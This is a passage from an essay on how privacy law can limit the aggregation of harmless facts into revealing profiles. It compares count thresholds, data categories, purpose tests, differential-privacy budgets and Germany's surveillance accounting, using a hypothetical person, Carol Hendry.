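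A survey by the legal scholars Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz, published in *The Supreme Court Review* for 2015, raises a different doubt about duration. In a broadly representative sample of American adults, the length of tracking made little difference to most people's expectations of privacy. This is a problem for Alito's version of the mosaic theory, according to which society accepts short tracking but objects to long tracking. It is less of a problem for *Maynard*, because a month of journeys can reveal more than a day's whether or not people have thought about it. The result fits well with *Chatrie*, where the majority held that brief tracking intrudes too.

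### Counting people

A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts transfers of Americans' data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to people and companies linked to them. For most data, the rule applies only to bulk quantities, which it defines with fixed numbers.

| Kind of data | Counts as bulk above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other detailed biological data, such as records of proteins | 1,000 people |
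| Biometric identifiers, such as faceprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Basic identifiers that are linked together | 100,000 people |

If a dataset mixes several kinds of data, the lowest relevant threshold applies to the whole dataset, so the rule takes some account of what data reveal in combination. Removing names doesn't exempt the dataset. The rule covers any amount of certain especially sensitive data, such as precise locations around listed government sites.

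Every threshold is a power of ten, which suggests that officials made rough estimates and did not measure how much danger the 1,001st phone adds. This imprecision is no objection to the rule. Most drivers know that 71 miles an hour is barely more dangerous than 70, and they can still obey a limit of 70. A company can count its records before it signs a contract, so unlike the deputy in Oklahoma, it can know in advance whether it will cross the threshold.

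The rule's weak point is that a large transfer of data can be split into smaller ones. It adds together a seller's transactions with the same buyer over twelve months, so a seller can't stay under the threshold by selling 900 phones' locations in January and another 900 in June. But a buyer could get 900 from each of ten brokers. The rule therefore also bans transactions meant to evade it, and to apply that ban officials must again work out somebody's purpose.

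Counting people measures how many are exposed, not how much anyone learns about each of them. A complete file on Hendry counts as only one person, so this kind of line suits a company that sells records by the million but gives almost no protection against a stalker.

### Kinds of data and kinds of machine

A line between categories of data, like the one in *Chatrie*, gives good warning, but somebody has to define the categories, and the definition can depend on a vague idea such as choice. Kerr has proposed a test for records like those in *Carpenter*. The police would need a warrant for any fact from a record if the record couldn't have existed before the digital age, people create it without a meaningful choice, and it tends to reveal their private lives. According to Tokson's review of Kerr's 2025 book, Kerr concludes that only logs of web browsing meet all three conditions. Kerr would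 leave out ride-hailing records, partly because people can drive, walk or take the bus. Tokson replies that a disabled person who lives far from a bus stop may have no other way to travel.

The larger problem for Hendry is still that each item in her file looks harmless on its own. The category therefore has to cover conclusions as well as sources, so that a system treats "Carol Hendry has multiple sclerosis" as health information, wherever it came from. This rule is hard to apply to a crawl, which draws no conclusions about her, but quite practical for an agent about to deliver a report.

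The legal scholars David Gray and Danielle Citron would focus on the technology instead. According to *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, they ask whether it could support broad and indiscriminate surveillance if the government could use it without limits. The answer depends on what the technology can do, at what scale and at what cost. If it could support such surveillance, they would treat every police use of it as a search, even a single lookup.

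This fits the roadside cameras better than any count of sightings, and it doesn't affect a reporter with a notebook. It is also vague, because nobody can say which camera turns a harmless network into an indiscriminate one. But the people who have to answer that question are city council members deciding what to buy, who have time to take advice, rather than a deputy sitting behind a car.

*The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* prefers a compromise that it finds in *Carpenter*. A judge first asks whether this type of data could, in bulk, reveal private matters, and then whether the amount in the case did so. The first answer can be reused in later cases. The second is still a judgment about quantity, so the deputy would again have to wait for the results to find out whether he had conducted a search.

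Gray and Citron designed their approach for the police, and it is harder to apply to general-purpose tools. The same agent, with the same capability, may expose Hendry to a stranger and plan her schedule for June. A rule for private parties based only on capability would have to forbid both uses or allow both.

### Purpose and use

Drawing the line by purpose separates cases that the other lines treat alike. An officer looking for a robber and an officer looking for his former girlfriend may search the same database for the same few seconds, but their purposes differ. The neighbour can see Hendry's car every Saturday without crossing the line, but he crosses it if he starts keeping a log so that he can catch her alone.

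Such a line is easy for honest people to follow, because they usually know why they are doing something, but it is hard for anyone else to prove their purpose. A liar can give an acceptable reason, and a suspicious official can misread an innocent pattern, as the IRS did with the restaurant owner in Iowa. Written reasons and logs help, because an officer who looks up the same woman forty times needs forty plausible reasons, and an auditor can compare them with the officer's cases.

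Courts probably couldn't draw this line on their own. Kerr points out that the Fourth Amendment has traditionally governed how police acquire information, not how they analyse or use it afterwards. Limits on use would mostly have to come from statutes, or from the contracts and policies of the companies that run the systems.

### A budget that runs out

Statisticians have a stricter way of dealing with many small disclosures, called differential privacy, which limits how much the result of an analysis can depend on any one person's record. An analyst adds random noise to the result, so that the same result would have been nearly as likely if that record had been different.

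Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's record, and let M be the noisy analysis. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible answers,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. When it is zero, the answer doesn't depend on the person, and nobody learns anything from the data. When it is small, an observer can hardly tell which of the two databases produced the answer.

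Losses add up across analyses. If someone runs k analyses with independent noise, the probability of a particular series of answers is the product of the separate probabilities. Changing one person's record can multiply each of these by at most e^ε, so it can multiply the product by at most e^(kε). The total loss from k analyses with a loss of ε each is therefore at most kε.

Suppose a hospital answers questions about how many local teachers have multiple sclerosis, with a privacy loss of 0.1 per answer. A man who knows the health of every teacher except Hendry thinks there is an even chance that she has the disease. One answer can multiply his odds by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, which raises his estimate from 50% to no more than 52.5%. After ten answers, the total loss is up to 1, and his estimate could reach 73%. After thirty, the total loss is up to 3, and his estimate could reach 95%.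 If the hospital limits the total loss to 1, it must stop after the tenth answer.

This is the only candidate that deals with all four complaints. The limit is a number, and the hospital can see how much of the budget remains. Splitting a question into ten parts gains nothing, because each part uses some of the budget. Two judges will also calculate the same total.

Somebody still has to choose the budget, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. The US Census Bureau allowed a total of 19.61 for the redistricting data from its 2020 census. Under the simple definition above, a loss that large could multiply an observer's odds by more than 300 million. The real leakage is surely far smaller, since kε is an upper bound, but the guarantee alone would reassure few people. A smaller budget would have made the counts less accurate, and people disagree about how much accuracy to give up for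 privacy.

The sum also covers only the analyses included in it. If a hospital and an insurer hold the same fact about Hendry and each allow a loss of 1, together they could reveal up to 2. This raises Kerr's question about state and federal agents again, and adding up the losses resolves it only if the two institutions track them in a shared record. For plate lookups, that record would be a central list of whom the police had been watching, which would itself be sensitive.

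More basically, the method works only for large groups. A landlord, a reporter or Hendry herself can't learn anything useful about her from an answer that would be almost the same whatever her record contained. Applying a strict budget to profiles would therefore ban them.

It is more useful in training. Google's VaultGemma, a small language model released in 2025, had a privacy loss of at most 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens, apart from a tiny chance of exceeding that limit. This restricts how much the model can memorise of any one passage. But Hendry's forum posts and her race results are in different passages, so her possible loss is the sum across all the passages that contain her data. The protection also made the model less capable, and Google compared its abilities with those of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

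### Germany's overall account

Germany has tried to apply a similar idea to the state. In 2005 its Federal Constitutional Court upheld the GPS tracking of a man suspected of taking part in bombings, whom several authorities had also been watching by other means. The court warned that measures acceptable separately might together amount to total surveillance, which the constitution forbids. It therefore required prosecutors to stay informed about every measure against a suspect and to document them all in the file. This directly answers one of Kerr's grouping questions, because it makes one office responsible for knowing about all the measures. The court did not say how many days of surveillance by one agency equal a day by another.

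In 2010 the same court struck down a law that made phone companies keep records of everyone's calls. It added that the state must not record nearly everything citizens do, and that each new scheme for storing data about people who are not under suspicion leaves less room for the next. The legal scholar Alexander Roßnagel concluded that lawmakers needed an overall account of surveillance (*Überwachungsgesamtrechnung*). The coalition that took office in 2021 promised to produce one, and the government later commissioned it from a Max Planck Institute in Freiburg. Researchers there had already designed a "surveillance barometer", which counts how often authorities use each power and weights the more intrusive ones more heavily.

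Unlike a privacy budget, an account of this kind has no agreed total and no natural unit. Nobody knows how many plate scans equal one wiretap, and weighting them differently could reverse a trend. The account also describes a whole population, so Hendry can't use it to find out whether officials have watched her too much. It is still useful to a parliament considering another surveillance power, because ministers tend to defend each one as a small addition.

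### How much vagueness is tolerable

Supporters of the mosaic theory often reply that judges apply vague standards all the time, as when they decide whether a driver was careless, a search reasonable or a workplace hostile. One group of scholars wrote that resolving such puzzles "is why we have judges". Kerr answered that applying a vague standard is different from inventing a theory whose own supporters can't explain how it works.

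He had a point in 2012, but judges have since applied the weak version in dozens of cases, and Tokson says the remaining difficulty arises in virtually every area of law. In his review of Kerr's book, he adds that forty seconds of video outside someone's home would hardly affect their privacy, while forty years of it would. A rule that treated the two alike would be clearer, but it would ignore the length of the recording, which is what people object to.

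A vague rule does less harm when people can avoid the cases it leaves unclear. The police often can, by applying for a warrant. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* notes that none of the cases it surveyed would have been in dispute if they had done so. But early in an investigation the police may not have enough evidence for a warrant, and Kerr points out that they traditionally gather it with methods that don't count as searches. Companies can take legal advice or collect less. But a neighbour who photographs a fallen tree can't get a judge's approval in advance, and one who feared a vague law could only stop taking pictures.

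When the law is unclear, American courts often admit evidence because the police acted in good faith, and they may still do so in Chatrie's case. The police then lose little by guessing wrong, and the suspect suffers most of the harm.

The objection that nobody can say when a series of observations stops being permissible is a serious one against punishing private people under a vague standard, but it is much weaker against requiring police to get a warrant or a company to justify itself in writing.

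### A different line for each actor

For police access to phone locations, a rule that covers the whole category of data works best, and after *Chatrie* it is the law. Roadside cameras need to be judged by what they are capable of when a city buys them. Each lookup also needs a recorded purpose, because an officer who is stalking someone needs only one sighting. Fixed numerical thresholds can work for companies that sell data in bulk, if the counts are totalled across buyers and sellers. A statistics office can use a privacy budget because it publishes facts about groups and controls its own releases.

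A developer training a model needs to combine three kinds of limit. Category rules can keep health forums out of the crawl, access limits can protect the stored copy, and a budget, preferably set per person rather than per passage, can restrict memorisation. Duration hardly matters here, and counting people would only confirm that the developer has copied data about nearly everyone.

For an agent, the most useful tests are why the user wants the information and what kind of conclusion the agent has reached. Before it delivers a report, the agent can check whether the report reveals someone's illness or where they live, and whether the task gives the user a reason to need that information. These checks still require a good deal of judgment, and some users will lie about their purpose. A limit on how much a user can gather about each target would catch some of the people who split their requests,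 but only if the company keeps a record of what they asked before.

There is no need to limit how many facts the reporter or the neighbour may gather. Reporters can already be sued over what they publish, and they have a strong free-speech defence against such a limit. The neighbour can go on noticing Hendry's car, but if he begins to follow it, stalking law can already apply.
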